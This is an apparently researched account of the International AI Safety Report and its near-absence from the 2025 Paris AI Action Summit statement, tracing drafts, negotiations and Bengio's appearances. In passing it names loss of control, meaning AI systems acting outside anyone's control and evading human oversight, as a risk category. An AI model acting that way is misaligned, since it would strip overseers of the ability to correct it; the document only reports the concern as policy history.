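# The International AI Safety Report at the 2025 Paris AI Action Summit

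## The report, its commission and the Paris summit

The International AI Safety Report reviews the scientific evidence on general-purpose AI, which can perform many kinds of task and includes large language models. It covers what these systems can do, what risks they pose and which technical methods might reduce those risks. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a Turing Award winner, chaired the work. The British government published the first full edition on 29 January 2025, twelve days before France and India opened the AI Action Summit in Paris. The British and French governments both presented the report as preparation for that meeting. The terms on which governments commissioned it partly explain how much difference it made there.

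### The commission at Bletchley Park

The report was commissioned at the AI Safety Summit, which the British government held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the first day, the countries attending agreed the Bletchley Declaration, promising to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks of frontier AI, then the usual term for the most capable models. Rishi Sunak announced the report on the second day. In the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), he recalled proposing a global expert panel the week before, modelled on the UN's climate panel. He said that every country had committed to nominate experts and that Bengio had agreed to chair.

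According to the chair's statement of 2 November, published as the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), Britain, as host, commissioned Bengio, and the countries represented agreed to support the report's development. The statement lists 29 countries, including Britain, China, France, India and the United States, plus the European Union. The UK government's launch-day press release, *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit*, described the report as "mandated by more than 30 countries". That wording implies a larger role for the other governments than the 2023 statement, in which they agreed only to support work that Britain had commissioned.

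The terms limited Bengio's team to summarising the best existing research on the risks and capabilities of frontier AI and pointing out where more research was needed. The team would produce no new material and make no policy or regulatory recommendations. It had to publish the report before the next summit in the series, and Britain would supply the secretariat, the staff who organise the report's production. The statement did not oblige later summit hosts to discuss the report or respond to it. It expressed only the hope that the findings would "help to inform" policy.

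### How the report came together

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set out the detailed rules on 1 February 2024. They gave Bengio the final say on the scope, the choice of writers and the content, including the wording of the final version. The Expert Advisory Panel, nominated by governments and international bodies, would meet at least twice, comment on drafts and see a near-final version. If its members could not agree, Bengio would decide, so no government could veto any of the text. Members who still disagreed could have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix. The secretariat, based in Britain's AI Safety Institute, recruited the writers, collated the panel's comments and advised Bengio on how to make the text suitable for policymakers.

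Several panel members were nonetheless officials in the governments that nominated them. France nominated Guillaume Avrin, its national coordinator for AI, and the United States nominated Saif Khan of the Department of Commerce. India nominated an academic, Balaraman Ravindran of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. France and India, the co-chairs of the Paris summit, therefore each had a nominee with access to the drafts. By July 2025, the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* membership notice also listed promoting the findings in their own countries among the panel members' duties.

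The rules provided for two publications, one in the second quarter of 2024 and one in the fourth. The British government released the first, an interim report drafted by sixteen writers, on 17 May 2024, days before the second summit in the series, which South Korea and Britain co-chaired in Seoul on 21 and 22 May. In his foreword to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio (2024) called it "only the beginning of a journey" and asked for criticism that the team could use in the final version.

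The final version had nearly twice as many writers as the earlier one. They added a discussion of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and reorganised the material to highlight evidence gaps and the difficulties policymakers face. Some twenty civil society organisations reviewed it, as did companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Writing stopped on 5 December 2024, and the report came out about a month behind the schedule set in the rules. Before it was published, OpenAI announced test results for its o3 model that were well above those of earlier models. Bengio (2025) responded with a chair's note at the front of *International AI Safety Report*, asking readers to bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the experts wrote their risk assessments.

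The report's scope had also widened since Bletchley. The final report sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use includes fake content, manipulation of public opinion, cyber attacks, and biological and chemical attacks. Malfunctions include unreliability, bias and loss of control, in which AI systems act outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Systemic risks concern labour markets, market concentration, the environment, privacy and copyright. The report therefore covers more than catastrophic risks, meaning risks of very large-scale harm, chiefly from biological or cyber attacks aided by AI or from loss of control. Its breadth matters for Paris because jobs and the environment were high on the agenda there.

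Under terms unchanged since Bletchley, the experts had full discretion over the content, and a disclaimer states that the report does not represent the views of any government. In a joint foreword, Clara Chappaz, France's minister delegate for AI, and Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, wrote that the report "lays the foundation for important discussions" at the Paris summit. In the British press release, Chappaz also called for the work to continue in the long term.

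### Ninety-six experts or a hundred

Accounts of the launch give two figures for the number of people involved. The UK government announced 100 experts in its press release and repeated the figure on the publication page (UK government, 2025). Bengio's foreword gives 96, as does *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025), a notice from Mila, the Quebec AI institute he founded. The report's own list of contributors confirms 96, made up of one chair, 33 panel members, a scientific lead, a lead writer, 28 other writers and 32 senior advisers. Adding the ten secretariat staff would give 106, so they do not explain the difference. The figure of 100 is most likely 96 rounded up.

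A more consequential discrepancy is that the press release and Mila's notice both describe the whole group as nominees of 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD (the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries). Those governments and bodies nominated only the 33 panel members. Bengio appointed the writers and senior advisers himself, as the rules provided, so nearly two-thirds of the people named in the report were not nominated by any government or international body. The publication page states more carefully that the 100 experts *include* the nominees.

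### The Paris summit

France and India co-chaired the summit at the Grand Palais on 10 and 11 February 2025. The first day was a forum for officials, companies, researchers, artists and civil society, and the second a plenary session of heads of state and government. The French organisers built an "AI Action Week" around these two days, starting on 6 February, which also included a scientific conference, a cultural weekend and a business day. Third parties held side events outside the forum and plenary. The French foreign ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) announced more than 100 events alongside the closing day alone.

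Five working groups, or tracks, prepared the summit: Public Interest AI, Future of Work, Innovation and Culture, Trust in AI, and Global AI Governance. Hundreds of participants had met in them since the summer of 2024. The Trust in AI track, led by the envoy Guillaume Poupard, covered safety and security and brought together more than 20 states, some 50 civil society organisations and around 30 companies. In the French government's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*, the organisers wrote that trust needed "science, solutions and standards". They said that Bletchley had begun to build a scientific consensus and that the time had come for technical tools and common standards. This view respected the report as a base for further work, but gave the leaders in Paris no particular reason to discuss it.

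The Paris summit was also several times larger than the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. In *France's AI Action Summit*, Laura Caroli of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wrote that Britain had capped Bletchley at 100 people from 30 countries, while Paris had more than 1,000 participants from more than 100 countries. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) gives a higher figure for Bletchley, about 150 representatives. Caroli added that the size of the Paris summit made consensus much harder to reach, though it suited France's aim of attracting investment.

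At Bletchley, participants expected to meet again at "AI Safety Summits" in South Korea and France, but Seoul hosted the "AI Seoul Summit" and France chose the name "AI Action Summit". Caroli reads "action" as meaning adoption of the technology. *From Safety To Action* (Neuillé, 2025) quotes a podcast interview in which Anne Bouverot, President Macron's special envoy for the summit, gave two reasons for the choice. She said that talk of safety tends to focus on risks and so hold people back, and that after two summits the hosts wanted to show that "you're not just meeting to meet". The name was not a reaction to the report, since ministers in Seoul were already using it in May 2024, eight months before the final version came out.

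### Four routes from a report to a summit

A report that makes no recommendations and is not binding can still influence a summit. Governments can cite or echo it in the text they agree, or give the people who produce it a mandate to continue. Organisers can include it in the programme, and speakers can discuss its findings. Each kind of influence would leave different evidence, which can mislead in different ways.

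The statements from the Seoul summit provide a baseline for the text agreed in Paris. In the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* ("The World and Japan" Database, 2024), ministers from 27 countries and the EU, including France and India, took note of the interim report. They resolved to advance future reports and looked forward to the final one "ahead of the AI Action Summit in France". A day earlier, the leaders of ten countries and the EU, including France but not India, had gone further. They declared in the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024) that they intended to use assessments such as the report to guide and align their policies, "where appropriate". It would therefore not have been unusual for the Paris text to cite the report.

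Echoes of the report in the Paris statement are much harder to judge. The Seoul ministers had already written about AI that helps people acquire chemical or biological weapons and AI that evades human oversight, so a sentence on either subject could have come from Seoul even if no negotiator had opened the report. Jobs and the environment pose the same problem, because the French preparations dealt with both independently of the report. An echo is good evidence of influence only when it contains something that readers could hardly have found elsewhere, such as a particular finding or the "evidence dilemma", the report's term for the choice between acting before the evidence on a risk is clear and waiting until it may be too late. The report could also have influenced the statement without affecting its wording, for example if a delegate read the interim report and then defended a clause that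 others wanted to cut. Only successive drafts of the statement, or testimony from people who were present, would show that.

Evidence of the report in the summit programme would be a named item about it in the official forum or plenary. There was reason to expect one, because Bengio had delivered the interim version at Seoul and wrote in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, an entry on his website, that he would present the final version at the French summit. But "at the summit" could mean a plenary slot, which would reflect the hosts' decision about what heads of government should hear, or a side event, which would reflect the organiser's interest and may have reached nobody who was negotiating. Bengio's presence in Paris is not evidence of either unless we know which room he was in and who was listening.

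A leader's speech counts as taking up the report if the leader names it or repeats one of its findings. A general remark that AI carries dangers does not count, because Sunak was saying that before the report existed. Open disagreement, such as an attack on the report's account of loss of control, would also count, because it shows that the speaker thinks the report needs an answer. Silence in a speech is weaker evidence than silence in the agreed text, because twelve days is a short time for a long technical document to influence a head of government's speech.

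A mandate to continue would take the form of a decision with specifics, such as a host institution, a chair, funding or a date for the next edition. Under the rules of February 2024, the secretariat already had to explore options for reports beyond that year. On launch day the UK government announced that it would keep the secretariat until a suitable long-term international home was agreed, and that Bengio would remain chair for 2025. The report was therefore set to continue for another year before the summit began, and only a commitment that went beyond this could count as an effect of Paris.

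## The drafting of the Paris statement and what it left out

The Paris statement mentions neither the report nor the interim report. It also does not mention any of the catastrophic risks that Bengio's team had assessed, although governments had written about such risks at both Bletchley and Seoul. People who followed the summit blamed the French hosts, American pressure or bad timing. The drafting papers suggest that timing explains very little and that American pressure explains less than some critics assumed.

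### Four weeks of drafting

Most of the public evidence about the negotiation comes from Brussels, because the European Commission needed and received permission to endorse the text for the EU from the Council of the European Union, where member states' governments meet. According to the Council's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence for People* (2025), the Commission announced on 19 November 2024 that it intended to endorse the summit's non-binding statements. On 2 December, the Council authorised it to negotiate them. The Commission then took drafts to a working party of national officials on 14, 21 and 31 January 2025 and invited written comments. On 4 February it submitted a final version, revised to reflect those comments.

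The British government published the report on 29 January, two days before the last of those meetings. Several sources gave Transformer, an AI policy newsletter, a draft of the statement dated 30 January, which it published in full in *Leaked* the week before the summit. This is probably the draft that the officials discussed on 31 January, since the register entry for the Austrian Parliament's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People* (2025) lists a video meeting that afternoon, comments from Austria and a draft statement bearing the same date.

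On 5 February the member states' ambassadors decided to vote in writing, and the Council asked for their answers the same day in its *Written Procedure to approve the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The Council extended the procedure twice, and its *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records that voting closed at 19:09 on 6 February with every delegation in favour. Only Italy attached a statement, reserving its decision on joining a planned platform for public-interest AI because it had too few details. No member state attached a complaint about safety or the report's absence from the text. The summit adopted the statement on 11 February, thirteen days after the report came out.

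These papers cover only the EU's part in the negotiation. They do not show what the US, British, Indian or Chinese governments asked France to change, or who first decided what the paragraph on safety should contain.

### One safety paragraph in three versions

Three nearly identical versions of the text are available: the leaked draft; the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), which it circulated on 7 February; and the adopted text, which the French president's press office released as the AI Action Summit's statement of the same title (2025).

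| | Leaked draft, 30 January | Council version, 7 February | Adopted text, 11 February |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries taking part | "XX" | "XX" | "over 100" |
| Limit to civil uses of AI | Not in the published copy | In a footnote | In a footnote |
| Founders of the public-interest AI platform | No names | No names | Nine countries, in a footnote |
| Other work on AI governance | Takes note of discussions in international forums | Mentions work on a "mapping" of governance | Takes note of discussions in international forums |
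| UN panel | Commitment to initiate it | Same wording | Same wording |
| Safety | One paragraph | Same wording | Same wording |
| The report | Absent | Absent | Absent |

The safety paragraph has three sentences. In the first, the signatories accept that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety". They then commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits and note "the voluntary commitments launched there". Finally, they promise to "keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity" and to continue work on transparency. Elsewhere, the word "safe" appears in two lists of adjectives, and safety is one topic in a set of questions for "global reflection". The wording of the safety paragraph did not change between 30 January and 11 February.

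The Paris statement does not mention the International AI Safety Report, although it lists nine earlier initiatives or bodies of work, including UN General Assembly resolutions, UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, and the work of the OECD, the G7 and the G20. It also refers to four coming meetings, including a summit in Kigali, and reaffirms a commitment to initiate a UN scientific panel that did not yet exist. The signatories backed new ways to collect evidence on jobs and energy, through a network of observatories on work and an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency, but they made no use of the review of safety evidence that governments had already paid for.

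The report carries a disclaimer that it represents no government's views, which might explain its absence from the list of "existing multilateral initiatives", since the nine items there are the work of intergovernmental bodies. The disclaimer does not explain why the report is missing from the safety paragraph, where the drafters praised the two summits that launched and received it and also mentioned the voluntary commitments.

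In the leaked draft, the participants "take notes of efforts and discussions related to international fora" where governments examine AI governance. The Council's version replaces this sentence with "We have worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance." The adopted text restores the earlier sentence, including the language error in "take notes".

The mapping probably refers to the work of the summit's governance track. *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, by the track's co-chairs, Singh and Verdier, describes seven months of work by 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations. The group tried to find enough agreement to draw a "cartography" of AI governance that would include safety frameworks. Singh and Verdier released the statement as co-chairs. Some participants may not have wanted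 their leaders to vouch for the exercise, but that is a guess.

The only change listed in the Council's cover note is "a minor update in the title", so the member states had almost certainly approved the mapping sentence on 6 February. Five days later, the EU endorsed a text without it. The organisers had either reopened the text after the vote or kept working on a separate version, so the wording could still change more than a week after the International AI Safety Report came out. The sentence that returned would also have been a suitable place to mention the report, because the ministers in Seoul had "taken note" of the interim version in much the same way.

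### Three sentences to look for

Readers can test whether the Paris statement reflects the report's account of catastrophic risk by checking it for three claims: that general-purpose AI could help people carry out biological or chemical attacks, that it could help them carry out cyber attacks, and that AI systems could come to act outside anyone's control.

The Paris statement does not mention biological or chemical weapons, cyber attacks or loss of control. The footnote limiting the text to civil uses of AI does not explain the omission of weapons, because the drafters described that limit as the approach of previous summits, and the ministers in Seoul still wrote about such weapons. The closest the statement comes to cyber attacks is the word "secure", which appears in two lists of adjectives. This gap matters a little less than the others because the summit produced a separate statement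 on cybersecurity. The closest it comes to loss of control is "human-centric", which is a very vague term.

The statement overlaps with other parts of the report. It covers labour markets, market concentration, energy use and intellectual property, all of which correspond to systemic risks in the report, and its reference to information integrity matches the report's discussion of manipulated public opinion. This overlap does not establish that the negotiators picked the parts of the report they liked, because the French preparations had covered work and the environment anyway and nothing in the statement's wording points to a particular finding. The statement also does not mention the report's "evidence dilemma", either by name or in other words.

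### What governments had agreed at Bletchley and Seoul

Transformer recalled that countries including France had accepted in the Bletchley Declaration that AI "poses significant risks". They wrote that "substantial risks may arise from potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control" and committed to risk-based policies. This wording covers loss of control fairly directly and the two kinds of attack in general terms. Because the declaration came a day before Sunak announced the report, it is a fair comparison for the wording on risk but not for whether a summit text should cite the report.

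Seoul is the fairer comparison on both counts because the ministers' statement there covered weapons and human oversight as well as the interim report. The final report was available by the Paris summit, which was chaired by two of the governments that had looked forward to it.

The ministers in Seoul had also agreed to identify thresholds at which the risk from a frontier model would be severe unless someone reduced it, and to define the capabilities that could pose such risks. They wrote that they had "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration in advance of" the French summit. This aim was weakly worded and not binding, but France had agreed to a text that made its own summit the deadline. The Paris statement contains no thresholds, no proposals and no new date for them, and it does not record whether governments had done the work.

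The Paris statement does not mention the report, so the governments there withheld from the finished version an acknowledgement that ministers in Seoul had given the interim one. The omission would mean little if no earlier summit text had mentioned the report.

The statement does not show how the omission happened. Perhaps nobody proposed a sentence, or perhaps someone proposed one and another government struck it out. The drafts of 14 and 21 January could settle part of this. The negotiators may have read the report despite the omission, and the statement is not evidence of what governments did at home with the report's findings.

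### Did the report come too late?

Judging by the dates alone, this looks plausible. Officials had discussed two drafts by 29 January, and the EU finished voting eight days later. Few negotiators will have had time in those eight days to read a long technical document and turn a finding from it into agreed language.

People can take note of a report without having absorbed it, however. The interim report had been public since May 2024, and writing on the final one had stopped almost six weeks before the January meetings began. France, the UN and the OECD, which all signed the Paris statement, had nominated members of the panel that commented on the report's drafts. The organisers knew roughly when the report would come out.

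The drafters also mentioned things that had not happened yet, including the Kigali summit and the UN panel. The report's late publication can explain why the statement contains none of the report's new findings, but not why the statement doesn't welcome the report or why it omits the older language on weapons and human oversight.

### The hosts' priorities

The French organisers wanted a broader summit than the previous two, as the Council's note of 4 February described, and the statement follows that plan. It lists three items under the heading "To deliver on these priorities": the public-interest AI platform, energy, and work. None came from the Trust in AI track, though it was not the only track left out, since the Innovation and Culture track did not get its own item either.

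Transformer reported that Anne Bouverot, Macron's envoy for the summit, had dismissed catastrophic AI risks as "science fiction" for which there was "no evidence", and it attributed the statement's lack of substance to her. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary published by the London defence think tank RUSI, similarly criticised the summit for playing down "exaggerated anxieties" about AI and for giving companies no official occasion to follow up the safety frameworks they had promised in Seoul.

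This explanation fits the documents best. The safety paragraph was already final in the text the organisers were circulating by 30 January, and it matches what they had been telling people about the summit for months. But the explanation is an inference from what the hosts wanted. Its weak point is that Clara Chappaz, also a French minister, had called the report a foundation for discussion in Paris in her foreword to it. Disbelief in catastrophic risk was also a poor reason to leave out a report with chapters on jobs and the environment, which the hosts could have cited without conceding anything to people worried about loss of control.

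France later sometimes described the summit only in terms of investment. In a May 2025 note for EU ministers, circulated by the Council as *AI and follow-up of the AI Action Summit* (2025), the French government called the summit a diplomatic and economic success. It singled out a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI and did not mention safety or the report. The note was for a meeting of telecommunications ministers whom France wanted to keep informed about that plan, so the omission is not very significant.

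The size of the event is a milder defence of the hosts, but a limited one. Caroli's point that consensus is harder among more than a hundred countries applies to the statement as well as to the discussions. But China, India and the United States had all accepted the Bletchley wording on misuse and control, and copying it would have been the obvious way to reach agreement quickly in Paris.

### What the United States reportedly asked for

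In RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, says The Times reported on the first day of the summit that the United States had made it a condition that the statement not refer to existential risk, the environmental impact of AI or the United Nations. Torchio (2025), in *The Paris Summit*, a commentary for the European Policy Centre in Brussels, lists the same three objections but gives no source, so she may be relying on the same report.

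Ó hÉigeartaigh made a stronger claim in a social media post during the summit, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*. He wrote that the statement, "under orders from the USA", could not mention the environmental cost of AI, existential risk or the UN.

The adopted text does not support this account. It refers to General Assembly resolutions, the Global Digital Compact that the Assembly adopted, and the UN panel. It also promotes an "international discussion on AI and environment" and welcomes the observatory on AI's energy impact. If the Americans set three conditions, the French ignored two of them. The statement does meet the condition on existential risk, but the draft of 30 January already met it eleven days before the newspaper's story.

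The French were probably already willing to leave out existential risk when the Americans pressed for it, and the Americans did not get the other changes they wanted. A host trying to secure an American signature would hardly have cut the wording on risk but kept "inclusive" and "sustainable" in the title. American pressure could still have influenced the leaked draft, which is dated ten days after Donald Trump took office on 20 January. His officials may have objected in that time, or the French may have removed in advance whatever they thought would offend him.

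In any case, a ban on references to existential risk would not have stopped governments from mentioning the report by its title. It might have excluded a sentence on loss of control, but not obviously one on biological or cyber attacks.

### Why Britain and the United States did not sign

The first list of signatories has 73 numbered entries. Estonia appears twice, which leaves 57 states, counting the Vatican, and 15 organisations. The figure of 61 countries in many news reports may come from the numbering, since entry 61 is the European Commission. China, France and India signed. Britain and the United States did not, and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that several other countries from the Bletchley process also refused. A country missing from the first list had not necessarily refused, since the Élysée expected that more countries might add their names within hours, according to a Guardian report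 in the Irish Examiner, *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI*.

The United States gave little official explanation for refusing to sign. The Times reported in *UK and US snub France by refusing to sign AI summit declaration* that the Trump administration opposed the language on "inclusive and sustainable" AI and had pushed for its removal. CSIS adds that the Americans reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the environment. Both accounts are consistent with Vice-President Vance's speech against heavy regulation, and with a prediction that Transformer had made from the leaked draft. Neither account lists as a reason the International AI Safety Report or existential risk, which the statement did not mention.

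A spokesman for the prime minister said that Britain agreed with much of the text but had not signed because the statement "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not "sufficiently address harder questions around national security". He added that Britain had signed other agreements in Paris, on sustainability and cybersecurity. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* quotes Downing Street as saying "This isn't about the US". The Guardian's reporter was told that the government was "not aware of the US reasons or position".

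Many people did not believe the British government's account of why it refused to sign. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found it difficult to say what in the text the government could disagree with. John Tasioulas, a philosopher at Oxford, attributed the refusal partly to "strategic alignment with the US" in the university's *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*. UKAI, a trade body for AI businesses, welcomed the decision partly because it kept open the chance to work closely with American partners. Before the summit, Herbie Bradley, who used to work at the British AI Safety Institute, had told Transformer that signing such a text would not be in the new American administration's interest, and that Britain should strongly consider declining if the Americans did.

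Of the two refusals, only Britain's could plausibly have stemmed partly from the report. Britain had commissioned and published it, and the attacks it covers, with biological weapons or malicious software, are national security questions. A British official who had read the report would have had good reason to call the Paris statement thin. Days after the summit, the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

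There is no sign, though, that this happened. The spokesman's explanation did not mention the report or depend on it. He also did not complain that the text ignored the report, though the government that produced it could easily have done so. Britain's wish to stay close to Washington is also enough to explain the decision.

### Critics and defenders of the text

The first criticisms responded to a draft leaked before the summit. Bradley told Transformer that the draft "says effectively nothing except for platitudes" and contained nothing concrete on technical research or government testing. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, which campaigns on AI risk, called it "a wasted opportunity" to build on Bletchley and Seoul. Nicolas Moës of The Future Society, an AI governance organisation, was more positive. He found the public-interest platform promising, called the energy observatory an "important step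 forward", and asked for stronger international efforts against systemic risks.

The Irish news site The Journal reported that Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, also attacked the leaked draft. His institute urged countries not to sign. He complained that the declaration "completely ignores the scientific and political consensus" on smarter-than-human AI that he believed governments had reached at Bletchley. This somewhat overstates the earlier agreement, because the passages that Transformer quotes from Bletchley concern misuse and control, and do not commit governments to any view about machines smarter than people. Tegmark was right, however, that Paris dropped language governments had already accepted.

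Fewer people remarked that the statement omitted the report. Alistair Knott, a computer scientist at Victoria University of Wellington, wrote in his slides *What happened at the Paris AI Summit* that the statement "doesn't even mention" a report that came out of Bletchley. Torchio found it telling that governments made no substantial commitments on safety "despite the publication" of the final version. Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, asked readers to imagine a Paris climate summit that ignored the reports of the UN's climate panel and produced an agreement that didn't mention climate change. The comparison overstates the AI report's standing, because no government had approved any of Bengio's text, while governments approve the climate panel's summaries line by line, which makes those summaries awkward to disown.

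Bengio's public reaction was restrained, and he did not ask why the Paris statement left out his report. In the response that Mowshowitz reproduces, he credited the summit with important discussions on health and the environment. He also wrote that science shows major risks on a timescale that should make leaders take them much more seriously, and that the summit had "missed this opportunity".

Tasioulas made the best case for the statement. He called it a "welcome shift" away from a rhetoric of safety focused on existential threats, and towards shared concerns about sustainability, human rights, inclusivity and the future of work. The critics mostly did not engage with this disagreement over which harms deserve a summit's attention. His argument is weaker as a defence of leaving out the report, because Bengio's team had written about jobs and the environment as well as weapons and loss of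 control. Governments that preferred to discuss work could therefore still have cited the report.

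## Where the report was presented during the Paris week

Between 6 and 11 February 2025, Bengio spoke or was due to speak at five known events in and around Paris. The organisers of three published programmes: the Institut Polytechnique de Paris' *AI, Science, and Society* (2025), the Paris Peace Forum's *Charting the International Governance of the AI-Cyber Nexus* (2025) and Renaissance Numérique's *AI Evaluation & Learning from High-Stakes Industries & Technologies* (2025). Evidence for the other two comes from journalists and participants, mainly Free Malaysia Today's *International report warns against loss of control over AI* (2025) and Tsinghua CISS's *Fu Ying’s Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025). At a sixth event, a panel inside the Grand Palais, a contributor to the report appeared without Bengio, its chair. McDermid's *AI Action Summit shows safe AI is a global problem*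 (2025) described the panel two days after the summit.

| Date | Event, place and organiser | Bengio's part | Audience | Place in the programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 February | Talk at the École normale supérieure (ENS), organiser unknown | Presented the report, length unknown | Apparently included reporters | Not in the press kit |
| 7 February | "AI, Science and Society", Institut Polytechnique de Paris | Plenary talk at 2 pm, probably 40 minutes, and a roundtable at 5 pm | Researchers, possibly diplomats | Official week, before the summit |
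| 9 or 10 February | "Governing in the Age of AI", Tony Blair Institute | Panel on the science of AI safety, length unknown | Included current and former ministers | Side event |
| Probably 10 February | Panel on trust, AI governance and industry commitments, Grand Palais | None | Forum participants | Summit |
| 11 February, 2.30 pm | Roundtable on AI and cybersecurity, Hôtel de la Marine, Paris Peace Forum | One of 13 listed participants | By invitation | Side event |
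| 11 February, 5.45 pm | Roundtable on testing AI, Renaissance Numérique, Microsoft and Impact AI | Ten-minute presentation of the report | By invitation | Side event |

The last column follows the programme in the French government's press kit, which separates the summit (the forum and plenary in the Grand Palais) from the week around it. Elsewhere in the kit, the organisers also called the whole week a summit. None of Bengio's known appearances took place at the summit as the programme defines it, although one was part of the official week.

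### The science days

Bengio's talk at ENS on 6 February is the first known presentation of the report in Paris. According to Free Malaysia Today, he told the audience that evidence of risks such as biological and cyber attacks was steadily appearing, and that he feared a loss of control in the longer term. He also said that DeepSeek, a cheap and capable Chinese model released the month before, had sped up the race between developers. He called for heavier international regulation and said he did not know how we would get through this without government intervention.

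That call was his own, since the report makes no policy recommendations. But the news site wrote in a picture caption that the report itself "pushed for tighter regulations". Anyone who learned of the report through coverage like this would have taken it for advocacy for tighter regulation, which did not help its standing with a host that was trying to attract investment.

The next day's conference at the Institut Polytechnique is the best evidence in the hosts' favour. Clara Chappaz, the minister for AI, and Anne Bouverot, Macron's envoy, had opened it on 6 February, and Philippe Baptiste, the research minister, was scheduled to close it. The institute listed two times, 2 pm and 2.40 pm, for the session that Bengio shared with Danielle Allen of Harvard. These are probably the starting times of the two talks, because the first morning's plenary has three times for three speakers. If so, he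 had about four times as long as he would get at Renaissance Numérique's event on the last day of the summit. He was also scheduled for a 5 pm roundtable with Allen, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Philippe Aghion, and the computer scientist Wendy Hall.

McDermid, who directs a safety research centre at the University of York, heard Bengio present the report that week, most likely at the conference. He does not name the venue, but he describes the talk after several others from the conference. The conference programme does not mention the report and gives no titles for the plenary talks. Bengio covered AI's capabilities, its risks and ways of reducing them. He said his biggest concern was the pace of change, since AI had advanced significantly even after the writers finished in late 2024. In the discussion that followed, people raised AI agents, cyber security and the concentration of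 power in a few organisations. McDermid recalled general agreement that reducing the risks would take policy as well as science and engineering.

Who else attended matters more for judging the report's influence. Ima Bello, who leads the Future of Life Institute's work on the summits, wrote on 31 January in *Context and Agenda for the 2025 AI Action Summit* (Bello, 2025) that the science days would give diplomats a scientific overview to use in the discussions on 10 and 11 February. She also listed the report among the summit's expected deliverables and said somebody would probably present it in Paris. If the diplomats came, Bengio's plenary was the closest thing to an official briefing on the report. No attendance list is public, and McDermid mentions no diplomats in his account of the conference.

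Any diplomats who came had little chance of getting what they heard into the Paris statement, because the EU's member states had finished voting on it the evening before Bengio's plenary. They could still draw on the material in conversations or speeches.

The conference also took up a task that governments had set themselves in Seoul. On the morning of 7 February, the OECD and Britain's AI Safety Institute held a session there on risk thresholds for frontier AI. The OECD said the session would cover how thresholds could or could not inform risk assessment, and how people were setting them in practice. The known discussion of thresholds in Paris took place at this academic conference, which the OECD called a "satellite event" of the summit.

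### Ministers at a side event

The forum run by the Tony Blair Institute, the former British prime minister's think tank, probably had the most influential audience of the side events. Bengio spoke in a session called "Advancing the Science of AI Safety" with Alondra Nelson, a professor at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice-minister of foreign affairs now at Tsinghua University. McDermid, who attended the meeting and the dinner at the Cercle de l'Union Interalliée, doubted he had ever been in the company of so many current and former ministers from so many countries. The speakers included Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, and Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister. McDermid doesn't say which ministers attended the safety panel.

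The date of the discussion is uncertain. Tsinghua CISS, Fu's research centre, gives 10 February, but the BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel* places it before the summit began that Monday. Sunday 9 February seems more likely, because the BBC's story reads as if written before the leaders' discussions, while the Tsinghua article appeared five days later. It would already have been Monday in Beijing during a Sunday dinner in Paris.

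The two accounts also differ on what Fu said about the report. According to the BBC, she thanked Bengio for a "very, very long" document, said that the Chinese translation came to around 400 pages, and admitted that she hadn't finished it. In the Tsinghua article, which leaves out the joke, she says that the report received much attention in China and highlights its statement that the choices of societies and governments will determine which path AI takes. She could well have said both. Together, the accounts show that Fu, who had long experience of Chinese diplomacy, knew the report and had read part of it, but that less than two weeks after publication its length had kept her from finishing it.

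She and Bengio also argued over open-source AI, which the report had covered under open-weight models. Fu thought that openness helped people find and fix safety problems. Bengio replied that it also left the technology open to misuse by criminals, though he conceded that problems were easier to spot in DeepSeek than in ChatGPT. This was a substantive discussion of the report's subject between its chair and a well-connected Chinese participant. Because it took place at a Tony Blair Institute event, it is evidence of what that think tank found interesting, but not of the summit's hosts' priorities.

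### Two roundtables on the last afternoon

On 11 February, during the leaders' day, Bengio's known engagements were elsewhere in Paris. The Paris Peace Forum listed him for a 2.30 pm roundtable on AI and cybersecurity, with participants from the OECD, Microsoft, Stanford and several security companies. The organisers announced the event on 21 January, eight days before the report came out, and did not mention the report. They wrote that a scientific consensus was forming on the main categories of AI security risk, while international cooperation to prevent severe ones was still "in its embryonic stage". Bengio may well have drawn on the report at the roundtable, but the listing is not evidence that he presented it.

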